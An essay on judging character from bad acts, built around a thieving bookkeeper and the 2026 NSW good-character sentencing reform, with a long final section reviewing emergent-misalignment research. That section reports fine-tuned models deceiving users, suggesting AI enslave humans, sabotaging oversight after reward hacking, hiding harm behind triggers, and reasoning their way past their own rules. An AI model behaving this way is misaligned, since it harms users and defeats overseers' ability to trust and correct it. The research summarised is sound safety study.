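Bad people often have good reasons to behave well. A thief needs clients to trust her, and a con artist may be scrupulously honest about small sums for months before stealing a large one. If a dishonest bookkeeper would treat watched accounts as well as an honest one would, we cannot tell whether a bookkeeper is honest from any number of clean watched accounts. In that case, observers are right to give one theft more weight than 146 honest relationships, and simply counting good and bad acts would be a mistake.

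Good conduct can still be evidence of good character under this argument, and the evidence is strongest when the person gives something up and has nothing to gain from appearing good. When the bookkeeper reports a billing error that her client would never have found, she gives up money she could probably have kept. An honest person is more likely to do this than a dishonest one, unless the dishonest one is trying to win the client's trust. Reporting the error would be stronger evidence if she did it anonymously, or for a client who was about to leave.

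Observers can misjudge a person by underestimating how often decent people do bad things. If they imagine that honest people never cheat, they will take a single exaggerated expense claim as proof of dishonesty. If Christian Miller is right that most people have mixed traits, many observers who condemn someone for a small lie would tell a similar one themselves.

People can also extend a judgement from one area of life to another where the evidence for it is much weaker. Someone who steals from helpless clients may be 100 times as likely to have committed a particular theft as someone who doesn't, while an unfaithful partner may be only twice as likely to have committed it as a faithful one. The theft would then justify no longer trusting the bookkeeper with confused clients, but not deciding that she must be having an affair. The philosophical claim that the virtues come together wouldn't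 justify that conclusion either, because someone can lack a perfect virtue without having the opposite vice.

So people are often right to give bad acts extra weight when predicting how someone will behave in similar situations, particularly if the act was grave and nobody was pressing the person to do it. This becomes a bias when they give minor faults the same weight or assume that behaviour in one area of life reliably predicts behaviour in all the others. The bookkeeper's neighbours would be right to worry if she offered to manage a confused relative's savings, but they would have much less reason to stop her from driving their children to school.

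## Acting on the verdict about a person: blame, trust, honours and sentencing

Once the thefts are public, several people have to decide what to do about the bookkeeper. The son of one of her victims wants to confront her. A friend had asked her to look after his daughter on Saturday, a local charity was about to name her volunteer of the year, and a judge must sentence her. They could all agree on whether she is a bad person and still not know what to do, because each needs to know something different about her.

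The son needs to know the least. To blame her for robbing his father, he has to know that she did it, that she understood what she was doing, and why she did it. Her generosity to her friends doesn't matter, since it did nothing for his father.

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) helps explain why blame for one act can still affect a whole relationship. He argues that blaming someone means judging that her action shows attitudes that damage her relations with other people, and changing how you relate to her accordingly. The friend has a lot to reconsider, including whether she should still look after his daughter on Saturday, while a stranger who reads about the case in a newspaper has hardly any relationship with her to change.

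### Trusting her with some things and not others

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something she cares about. Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) also treats trust as limited to particular matters. So it is consistent for the friend to trust the bookkeeper with his daughter but not with his mother's accounts.

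Unlike Baier, Hardin thinks I trust you when I believe you have an interest in looking after my interests, usually because you want our relationship to continue. This fits most of the bookkeeper's record. Her other 146 clients can dismiss her if they find something wrong, which gives her a reason to serve them honestly that she lacks with a client who can't notice a theft. If Hardin's account explains her conduct, people should trust her only where they would find out if she let them down.

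Baier thinks that trusting someone means relying on her goodwill, and that we can rely on people without trusting them. Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. Similarly, a client can rely on the bookkeeper to keep honest accounts without trusting her, if the client's daughter checks every statement. The friend wants more than reliability from someone who looks after his child, because he can't check what happens while he is out.

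If his daughter is nine, the arrangement is probably safe, because she can tell him what happened and nothing about the thefts suggests that the bookkeeper would want to hurt her. If she is a baby, he has to think harder about what triggers the bookkeeper's behaviour. A baby can't report anything, so if the bookkeeper mistreats anyone who can't find out or complain, the daughter is as much at risk as a client with dementia.

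Limited trust is therefore unsafe when people know the trigger only roughly. The friend can accept more uncertainty when he has less to lose. If he thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that she neglects anyone who can't complain, he might still ask her to feed his cat for a weekend, but the risk is far too high for him to leave a baby with her.

Limited trust can also fail when the motive behind the thefts is general. If the bookkeeper steals out of greed, the baby is in little danger, and the friend should worry more about the cash in his desk. But if she despises helpless people, she might leave the baby crying for an hour and never touch the cash. Either motive could explain the four thefts, so the friend can't tell where to limit his trust until he knows which one she had.

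People can also cross the limit without noticing. A client who is safe with her today may develop dementia and then be unable to see that he should stop trusting her. He has to protect himself while he is still well, for instance by naming a second signatory.

### Contempt and shame

A firm can refuse to let someone handle money without thinking less of her as a person, as it might with an honest employee who can't add up. But the victims' families will probably think less of the bookkeeper. They may feel contempt for her, which means looking down on her and not only resenting what she did. Shame is a similar attitude toward oneself. People who feel guilty think they did something bad, whereas people who feel ashamed think there is something bad about them.

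Doris's picture of character as a patchwork of good and bad traits suggests an objection to contempt and shame. Just as fear is fitting only if its object is dangerous, contempt seems fitting only if its object is a low sort of person. If nearly everyone's traits are mixed, contempt and shame nearly always misrepresent their objects. We could still resent the bookkeeper's thefts, and she could still feel guilty about them, because resentment and guilt don't depend on what the rest of her character is like.

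Michelle Mason defends contempt in *Contempt as a Moral Attitude* (2003). One of her examples is Jean-Luc Godard's film *Contempt*, in which a woman comes to despise her husband, a screenwriter, because he seems willing to leave her alone with a producer who is attracted to her and can help his career. Mason argues that contempt like the wife's can be justified if it responds to a real and serious failure to meet a standard the person ought to meet. The husband may also be talented and good company, but those qualities don't answer his wife's complaint.

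Macalester Bell answers the objection more directly in *Globalist Attitudes and the Fittingness Objection* (2011). She argues that it rests on a mistaken view of how we assess people when we hold these attitudes. We can have contempt for someone without believing that all of her traits are bad, because we can treat one trait as more important than the others. Which traits deserve this importance depends partly on our relationship with the person.

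This reply works well for the victim's son. He knew the bookkeeper only as the person who looked after his father's money, and in that role her dishonesty with confused clients matters more than anything else about her. If someone tells him that she once lent a friend £500, he can believe it and still despise her. His contempt would misrepresent her only if it led him to believe something false, such as that she had never been kind to anybody.

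The friend, by contrast, has known her for years mainly as someone who turns up when people need help, and she sat with him in hospital. If Bell is right, the friend may give this more weight than the son does, so the son can have contempt for her and the friend can go on respecting her without either being wrong. But the friend can't ignore the thefts. If she helped him because he could thank her and would notice if she didn't, the thefts change the meaning of her help too. He would need to know whether she ever went out of her way for someone who couldn't repay her.

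If our relationship to someone decides which of her traits matter most, as Bell replies, a neighbour who dislikes the bookkeeper's loud voice could use this to justify despising her. Bell can partly avoid this problem. In *Hard Feelings* (2013), she argues that contempt is especially apt for "vices of superiority", such as arrogance and racism, in which a person wrongly treats others as beneath her. A loud voice isn't such a vice. Robbing people because they are confused may well be one, if the bookkeeper thinks their confusion makes them less important than she is. If she steals from weakness and hates it, she isn't looking down on them, and resentment seems more suitable than contempt.

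Kant had a different worry about contempt, which Bell's point about fittingness doesn't answer. He held that even a vicious man keeps a claim to respect as a human being. The son can probably meet this demand if he still thinks the bookkeeper should have a fair trial and a chance to explain herself. He would find it harder to meet if he stopped listening to her, which is a common effect of contempt and would also prevent him from noticing if she changed.

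Her own shame might make her either reform or hide. In *Two Faces of Shame*, June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) followed 476 people for a year after their release from a US jail. Those who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Those more prone to shame tended to blame others for what they had done, which was associated with more reoffending, but shame without such blaming was associated with less. The study measured people's general tendencies, not how they felt about a particular crime, so it applies to the bookkeeper only loosely. It suggests that the families needn't hope she feels no shame, but should be wary if she starts telling them that what she did was their fault for never visiting.

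### Honouring someone who has done serious wrong

The charity has to decide whether to go ahead with its award. In *When Artists Fall* (2019) and *Honouring and Admiring the Immoral* (2021), Archer and the philosopher Benjamin Matheson distinguish admiring someone, which a person can do privately, from honouring her, which is a public act. It can be fitting to admire the films of a director who has done terrible things, because the films may be as good as they seem, but it doesn't follow that anyone should give him a prize.

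One of Archer and Matheson's cases is Roman Polanski, who fled the United States in 1978 after pleading guilty to unlawful sex with a 13-year-old girl. In 2003 he won the Academy Award for best director, and some of the audience stood to applaud. Archer and Matheson argue that honours like this can suggest that the wrong was unimportant. Such honours can also raise the offender's standing, so people are more inclined to believe him and less inclined to believe his accusers.

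The people giving the award could reply that it was only for directing. This is a reasonable defence, since the voters were judging a film. But an audience can't easily applaud a man's directing without also applauding the man. Organisers can more easily confine an award to one achievement if they name the achievement, keep the ceremony small and don't hold the winner up as an example. They could also acknowledge the wrong in public, which would make it much harder to take the award as a sign that they thought the wrong trivial.

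A prize for the best-kept allotment would be easy to confine in this way, and the bookkeeper could probably keep hers. But a "Volunteer of the year" award would present her as someone whose concern for other people is worth imitating, and her victims' families know that this concern did not extend to the people she harmed. Even if she volunteered more hours than anyone else, the charity could thank her for those hours in a letter and give the award to someone else.

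The charity needn't require a clean record, which a critic might say would rule out everyone. It could ignore a winner's short temper, because nobody would think it was endorsing short tempers. The thefts are much more serious, and they are also failures of the quality the award is for.

Honours can also do harm more directly. The British television presenter Jimmy Savile raised millions for hospitals and received a knighthood in 1990. After he died in 2011, investigators found that he had sexually abused patients in some of the hospitals he helped. His fame and good works had given him access to wards and made complaints against him hard to believe. A charity that honours the bookkeeper might similarly help her find clients, since the families of people with dementia want someone with a good reputation.

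### Arguing from character to conduct in court

At a US federal trial, before any sentencing, Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using evidence of a person's character to prove that she acted in accordance with it on a particular occasion. Suppose the bookkeeper is on trial for the fourth theft only. The prosecutor may not tell the jury about the other three to argue that she is the kind of person who steals from confused clients and so committed the fourth.

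In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that the rule exists because jurors may give a bad record too much weight, not because character is irrelevant. They may convict someone without properly considering the charge, or want to punish her for things she isn't on trial for. The rule seems a sensible precaution, given how readily people extend a judgement from one area of life to another.

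But the rule has large exceptions. Prosecutors may use other wrongs to prove something besides character, such as a motive, a plan or the absence of a mistake. If the bookkeeper says she misread her fee agreement, the prosecutor can bring in the three earlier thefts to show that a fourth identical mistake is unlikely. And if she calls a witness to testify that she is honest, the prosecutor may challenge that testimony.

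Another rule, 406, allows evidence of a habit to show that someone acted in line with it. The drafters followed the legal scholar Charles McCormick, who described a habit as a person's regular response to a repeated, specific situation, and character as something more general. By that description, a disposition becomes more like a habit as it gets narrower and more reliable. The bookkeeper's thefts would probably still not qualify, because courts look for many instances and nearly automatic conduct, such as always taking the stairs two at a time. She stole only four times, and each theft took weeks of planning.

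In 1994, Congress made a more direct exception for sexual offences. Rule 413 lets a court admit evidence that a defendant accused of sexual assault has committed other sexual assaults, and Rule 414 does the same for child molestation. The jury may use this evidence for any relevant purpose, including to judge what the defendant is disposed to do. Judges can still exclude it if it would be too unfair.

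Supporters argued that these crimes often have no witness except the victim, and that few people are disposed to commit them, so a history of them reveals a lot. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, opposed the rules, partly because it feared that juries would convict people for their past. Both sides have a point, but the rules sort evidence by type of crime, which may not match the defendant's disposition. An assault on a partner ten years ago is admissible in principle at a trial for assaulting a stranger, although it may predict much less than an earlier assault on another stranger in similar circumstances.

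### Good character as a reason for a lighter sentence

These limits mostly disappear at sentencing. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't generally apply there, and US judges may consider almost anything about a convicted person's background and character. In many countries, defendants use this freedom to present the good side of their lives.

Judges in England and Wales can reduce a sentence for good character or exemplary conduct, such as charity work. Under Sentencing Council guidelines, this factor counts for less as the offence gets more serious, and it should normally carry no significant weight for the most serious sexual offences against children. If an offender like Savile used a good reputation to commit or hide an offence, the judge may treat that reputation as a reason for a heavier sentence.

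The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) went further in 2026 and passed a law to abolish good character as a reason for leniency. NSW Sentencing Council's *Good character at sentencing* (2025) explains the earlier law, which came largely from the case of Ryan, a priest who had sexually abused boys over 20 years. His sentencing judge accepted that his character was otherwise unblemished but gave him no credit for it, because people expect good character of a priest. In 2001, a majority of Australia's High Court held that this was a mistake. A judge had to ask whether the offender was "otherwise of good character", disregarding the offence, and give him at least some leniency if he was.

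A judge following the *Ryan* approach would set the thefts aside and assess the rest of the bookkeeper's life. A person with one narrow vice does very well on this test because the judge has excluded that vice. Two of the High Court judges in *Ryan* thought that a court should be free to give the remaining good character no weight if the crimes were bad enough.

In 2008, Parliament added the "special rule", which prevented people convicted of child sexual offences from relying on good character or a clean record that had helped them commit the offence. The NSW Sentencing Council reports that campaigners complained the rule often didn't apply when the offender was a relative or family friend, because courts couldn't find that his reputation had given him access to the child.

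The Council's majority recommended abolishing the factor for all crimes. They argued that nobody can define good character clearly, that it doesn't reliably predict whether someone will reoffend, and that rewarding it amounts to "moral book-keeping". They were also concerned about victims, who may find it traumatic to hear a court call the offender a good person, and about offenders from disadvantaged groups, who often have less access to this mitigation.

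Two members dissented. They thought an offence committed out of character, perhaps in a moment of bad judgement under pressure, deserves less blame than the same offence by someone who lives that way. They pointed out that many people from poor backgrounds live decent lives, so the remedy for unequal access is better legal help. They said there was no evidence that courts had been passing unjustifiably lenient sentences because of good character. But they agreed that judges should be free to give good character no weight.

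The report became public on 1 February 2026, according to the NSW Sentencing Council, and that month the government introduced the *Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Amendment (Good Character at Sentencing) Bill 2026* (NSW Parliament, 2026). The bill would have stopped courts from considering evidence offered solely to establish good character, but let them use the same evidence for other purposes. Opposition and crossbench members of the upper house then limited the ban to sexual offences. Shadow attorney general Damien Tudehope explained that they wanted judges to have discretion to ignore good character when sentencing for other crimes. The Greens' *‘Good’ character removed as a consideration in sentencing for sexual offences* (2026) defended the narrower ban because it let women who had retaliated against abusive partners present evidence of their good character. The NSW Government objected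 that courts could still find people to be of good character after they had killed a partner or caused a death by dangerous driving.

Parliament passed the narrower version on 12 May, and the next day the government introduced another bill covering all offences, NSW Parliament's *Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Amendment (Good Character) Bill 2026* (2026). It passed both houses by 4 June and received assent on 23 June, according to the official record. At the end of August, the law had not yet started because the government had not set a date, according to AC Law Group's *NSW has introduced reforms to the ‘good character’ as a sentencing factor*. Until it starts, a judge in the state can still count good character in favour of someone like the bookkeeper.

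Other Australian states have been more cautious. AAP's *Victim relief as key sentencing test to be abolished* reported that most states and territories restrict the use of good character in sentencing only for many child sex offenders. Tasmania's *Sentencing Amendment (Good Character) Bill 2026* would extend the restriction only to a defined list of serious offences.

The dissenters' point about blame applies well to someone who steals once in a crisis. It doesn't help the bookkeeper, because stealing from a client with dementia isn't out of character for someone who has done it at every opportunity. Even under the old law, evidence of good character might not have reduced her sentence much. The NSW Sentencing Council notes that courts already give good character less weight when an offender repeated the crime, planned it carefully or abused a position of trust, and she did all three.

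A long record across many situations helps predict how a person will behave, even if, as the majority observes, her behaviour "cannot be entirely predicted" from her character. A judge doesn't need a perfect prediction, so the majority's argument is weaker than it looks. Still, the reform lets judges hear such evidence when they estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. A judge could hear that the bookkeeper had dealt honestly with 146 clients and conclude that she would be unlikely to steal again if a court barred her from handling the money of anyone who couldn't check it.

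The reform removes the extra discount for being a good person apart from the crime. This discount is hard to defend, because the bookkeeper's kindness to her friends did not make the thefts less wrong or less deliberate. The dissenters' more serious worry is that courts will become too cautious and exclude evidence they ought to hear. An abused woman who attacks her partner may need to show that she had never hurt anyone before, because that helps explain why she did it this time. The law seems to allow this, but she would depend on the judge to see that she was offering the evidence to explain the attack, not to show that she is a good person.

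## Whether a narrow harmful disposition spreads or stays narrow in language models

Researchers can test experimentally whether a narrow harmful disposition spreads in a language model. They train a well-behaved model to do one harmful thing, then ask it about other subjects. If it starts to give harmful answers on many of them, they call the result emergent misalignment. Nobody can run this experiment on people, so criminologists have to work from the records of those who have already offended.

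### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary help with a program and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention.

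The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, it also gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When the researchers asked it for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

To find out what had caused the change, the team trained other models for comparison. One learned from similar tasks with secure code, to test whether any training on code would have the same effect. It didn't become broadly harmful. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class, as a referee noted in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently from the original insecure-code model, so the change wasn't just a loss of the habit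 of refusing.

The comparison with requested code is the most informative. The code was insecure in both cases, but the model deceived the user in one and did as the user asked in the other. Similarly, a bookkeeper who empties an account because the client wants to close it hasn't shown anything bad about herself. But the contrast may be less sharp than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, where even training on requested insecure code made a model significantly worse.

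Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code when a certain phrase appeared in the request, and secure code otherwise. It gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too, but only when the phrase was present. Its disposition therefore had a narrow trigger but affected many subjects. The bookkeeper would be like this if, whenever she was alone with a confused client's account, she stole from him, lied about his medicines and encouraged him to quarrel with his daughter.

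### How consistently the harm spreads

The 20% figure comes from one model and one set of questions, and later results vary a great deal. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, repeated the experiment on three sizes of GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. They scored answers to provocative questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful), keeping only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, so a typical answer would have scored lower. The average was 0.07 before the training, 0.39 after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and 0.71 after training on only 800 trivia questions with wrong answers.

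The effect is much less reliable in open-weight models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared insecure-code and secure-code training in 12 of them and repeated the training in 11. Only two of those 11, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly worse after insecure-code training both times. Three gave inconsistent results, and six showed no consistent harmful effect. The two clearly affected models are among the largest tested, but size doesn't fully explain the results, because a model with 120 billion parameters was unaffected while one with 30 billion was sometimes affected.

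Even when the harm spreads, it spreads unevenly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on several kinds of bad behaviour. Deception increased in all eight, including Gemma 4-31B, which changed little overall. The benchmark measures each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become. Gemma's score for deception was 0.425, so if it had been deceptive 60% of the time before the training, that would have risen to 77% afterwards. All eight models also became less coherent, so some of the apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability. The two newest models were the least affected, but the benchmark showed no consistent trend toward safer models.

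Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found large differences between questions. They could partly predict these differences from a model's internal activity on each question before the harmful training. The pattern therefore seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the harmful examples. If so, the same harmful training won't necessarily have the same side effects in every model.

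### A model that gives only bad medical advice

A model may still be able to learn one harmful behavior without becoming more broadly harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such a model and then asked why ordinary training rarely does.

One team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. In early runs, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't confine the harm to medicine. The harm still spread when one-sixth of the examples were bad. When there were few enough bad examples to prevent the spread, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

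The researchers then changed what the training rewarded. Fine-tuning normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in the examples. They added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on subjects other than medicine:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × change on other subjects

They measured the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general test questions.

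So a language model can have a narrow harmful disposition much like the bookkeeper's. This model is a counterexample to the idea that a model can't be bad in one respect without being bad in others, which the reciprocity of the virtues might suggest. But it took a special penalty to produce it, and Soligo and colleagues wanted to know why.

The researchers compared the narrow model with the generally harmful one in three ways. First, they found that the general model fitted the medical examples better with a smaller change from the original model, which they call being more efficient. Second, they added random noise to what each model had learned, and the narrow model got worse faster, so it was less stable. Third, they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model on bad medical advice, and it became generally harmful.

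Surprisingly, a generally harmful model is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrowly harmful one, even though only medical examples count toward that loss. One of the researchers suggested that this may be because a narrow model has to recognise a medical question before it gives bad advice, and training penalises it heavily whenever it fails to. The team hadn't yet tested this explanation.

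Suppose the narrow model recognises medical questions 95% of the time. It then gives the bad answer a probability of 90%, but when it misses one, it gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.1%. The general model gives the bad answer a probability of 80% every time. On average, the narrow model is more likely to give the bad answer (about 86% against 80%). But the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the average losses are:

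- narrow model: 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.45
- general model: 0.22

The general model has about half the loss because it never fails badly. This might not be the real explanation, since language models are very good at telling when a question is about medicine. If the narrow model recognised every medical question in this example, its loss would fall to 0.105, below the general model's.

The result concerns which solution training finds most easily. It doesn't show that a model must be harmful in other ways to give bad medical advice. A developer who ignores other subjects during training will probably get a broadly harmful model, at least if it resembles the models tested, but one who penalises changes on those subjects can get a model that is harmful only in its medical advice. Something similar could be true of people, if becoming callous toward everyone takes less effort than becoming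 callous toward a few and staying kind to the rest, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is.

### Whether the spread is as broad as it looks

One critic thinks researchers have exaggerated how broadly the harm spreads. Bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both answers to someone asking what to do, so a model that goes from giving one to giving the other has generalized only a little. Insecure code is much less like ordinary conversation, and training on it has weaker effects. In one open-weight model, it led to harmful answers only about 5% of the time.

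The critic also objected that the original 20% came from questions Betley and colleagues had selected. According to the critic, on a larger set they had fixed in advance, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, and the comparison model trained to comply with harmful requests gave them almost as often (5.2%).

Soligo replied that this is mostly a disagreement about what counts as broad. Her team distinguishes subjects by their meaning, not by whether an answer is advice. Recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from telling someone to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband, even though all three are advice. She also cited an OpenAI result that might persuade the critic. A model trained on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human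 oversight.

Soligo is right that a model that learned from bad vitamin advice and now recommends murder has changed a great deal. But the critic makes a good point about distance, which matters for predicting what a model will do. If harm spreads more easily between similar tasks, a model with one known fault is most likely to have others close to it. The same was true of the schoolchildren whose cheating on one test only weakly predicted cheating on another. The critic's figures are also a reason not to quote 20% as the rate for any question a user might ask.

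### A character learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers an explanation of why the harm spreads. To predict the next word in a novel or a court transcript, a model has to learn how people of many kinds talk and behave. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Users then mostly deal with the Assistant, much as a reader deals with a character rather than the author.

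On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who hides security flaws in code for a trusting user is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more like a malicious person, who would also do harm in other ways. If the user asks for insecure code, providing it is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

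Bayes' rule shows why a few examples might matter so much. Suppose that a malicious programmer would hide a flaw in half of his answers and a decent one would leave a flaw by accident in 5%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, four flawed answers make them even. But if the user has asked for a flaw and both programmers would provide one, the odds don't change. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only revises such odds.

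Some of the best evidence for their view comes from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Researchers fine-tuned models on wrong answers in each of several subjects. A model trained on false information about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when someone asked it for quick ways to make money. The harm also spread when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well.

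The researchers then looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after the bad training. In ordinary text, one of these patterns was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The original model gave harmful answers when the researchers strengthened this pattern, and the badly trained models became less harmful when they weakened it.

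These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the pattern contributes to the behaviour, but they don't show that it is the only cause. Weakening the pattern almost completely stopped the harmful behaviour in the model trained on insecure code, but it worked less well in one trained on false legal information. Strengthening it enough to cause harmful behaviour also made some answers incoherent.

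The damage was also easy to undo. After only 120 examples of secure code, OpenAI's insecure-code model gave no misaligned answers on the same tests. We wouldn't expect a person who had become malicious to recover after a few days of honest work. Recovery was less complete in Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, where training on correct examples reduced the trivia models' average harm score from 0.71 to 0.43. The smaller models rated themselves as much less harmful after this second round of training, but their answers remained fairly harmful, so a model's self-description isn't a reliable sign of recovery.

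### Character as a hidden variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They think fine-tuning can change a hidden variable, which they call character, that governs how a model responds across many subjects. They use "persona" only for the behaviour users can see. On this account, a model with a bad character could present a good persona if nothing in the conversation brings the bad character out.

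To test this, they took questions about health, careers and car maintenance and wrote answers in an evil, a flattering or a fabricating style. They compared two small models trained on the evil answers with the same models trained on answers that were merely wrong. Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment on other questions than training on the wrong ones, which produced almost none. The evil models hadn't simply become less capable, since their scores on a test of general knowledge hardly fell, whereas training on wrong answers did lower the scores.

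This is good evidence that the apparent motive in the examples matters as well as their accuracy. But the comparison is somewhat tilted towards that explanation, because the researchers had already put the malice into the training answers. A model trained to sound evil about cars that also sounds evil about careers is less surprising than one trained on insecure code that recommends enslaving people. The finding that wrong training answers do almost no damage also conflicts with OpenAI's results. This may be partly because the researchers used small models, and partly because they counted an answer as misaligned only if it clearly showed intent to harm or promoted something illegal or unethical.

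The two explanations are compatible. Marks and colleagues trace the bad character to the text a model learned to predict, while Su and colleagues say more about how it could remain hidden. Both explanations predict that a model's harmful answers should be consistent with one another, as the behaviour of one sort of person would be.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence that the dispositions a model shows after narrow harmful training may not fit together well. They asked four models to play different characters and fill in a questionnaire about moral values. After training on insecure code, the models' answers varied too much between characters, with a measure of this variation rising by 55% on average. A measure of their consistency when playing the same character fell by 65%. When the models answered without playing anyone, their answers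 clustered near the top of the scale, unlike the original models' answers when playing a toxic character.

Costa and Vicente conclude that the training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If this damage accounts for most of the spread of harm, the spread looks less like a person turning bad than like an injury that disturbs her judgement. But the damage could occur alongside a shift toward a villainous character, and it doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI's researchers could increase or reduce the harm using a pattern linked to villains. How the behaviour spreads across tasks still seems unclear, as Nature Asia (2026) reported of the Betley experiment.

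### Narrow training in good conduct

If training selects a character, good conduct on one subject should spread as well. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse anything. More than 90% of its answers to a set of harmful requests were unsafe.

The researchers trained versions of the model on 500 examples of ordinary help and 500 good responses to requests from only one category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed examples that also belonged to certain other categories, such as weapons, to test the models on subjects missing from the training. Across a broad range of harmful requests, even the version that improved least gave harmful responses 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Versions trained on every category were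 safer still, so the good conduct spread widely but not completely.

A sceptic could say that the models had learned only to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. This simple habit would lower the rate of harmful answers without improving their character. We wouldn't call a bookkeeper kind just because she avoided most harm by turning down every unusual request.

The researchers could check this because they had written the good responses to follow four different sets of principles. Three were based on consequences, duties and virtues, and the fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. After training a version of the model on each set of responses, they asked it whether it agreed with statements typical of each outlook. The version trained on consequences tended to agree that results matter more than rules, even though its examples concerned only harassment or illegal acts.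 The duty and virtue versions also took on the expected views, while the subordinate version did so less clearly.

If the models had learned only to refuse, we would not expect them to differ in this way. The result is still modest, since agreeing with a statement about ethics is much easier than acting on it. But it suggests that a narrow set of examples can shift a model's general outlook in the direction of those examples, whether or not they are harmful.

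### Harm that stays in one place

Developers often try to repair a broadly harmful model by training it on more good examples, but this can narrow the harmful behavior without removing it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved such a model's behavior in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps on its own, such as running programs and editing files.

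This model started with a broad fault, and the training removed it only from the kind of situation the training covered. Anyone who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the training had worked. The bookkeeper's fault might have become narrow in a similar way, if she once stole from everyone and stopped only with clients who caught her.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing good examples with the bad ones, adding a round of training on good answers afterwards, and wording the training requests so that they ask for the bad behaviour. Each remedy could make a model look safe on standard tests, but some models still gave harmful answers on many subjects when a request resembled the original bad training. The remedies reduced the overall amount of harm but made the remaining harm harder to find, because nobody could list in advance all the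 features of a request that might bring it out.

Su and colleagues produced a trigger of this kind on purpose by training models on 500 harmful answers to requests that contained the trigger and 500 good answers to the same requests without it. The models then showed the bad character when the trigger was present and behaved almost normally when it wasn't.

In these cases, the trigger is narrow but the harm it sets off may be broad. Another experiment comes closer to the model that refuses harmful requests unless they arrive as a half-finished table. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) started with gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained versions of it to follow a written constitution of five rules, including to be honest and to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm.

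The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests written in one unusual form and to penalise them for answering the same requests written in plain words. After 60 rounds, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the unusual form, up from 8%. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, but they nearly caught up after another 60 rounds.

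Most of the harm stayed in the area where the researchers had introduced it. The original model became hardly more willing to answer harmful requests when they were put plainly, but it answered somewhat more of them when they were put in another unusual form. None of the models developed the extreme misalignment that Betley and colleagues had described. But every model took harmful actions more often in a separate test where it worked on its own as an agent. The original model also lied more in an honesty test, while the models with a constitution showed hardly any increase.

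The models differed most in how they reasoned before a harmful answer. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that the rules didn't apply. One model reasoned that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", and another that a request about fraud was acceptable because the crime wasn't violent. After the same training, the original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

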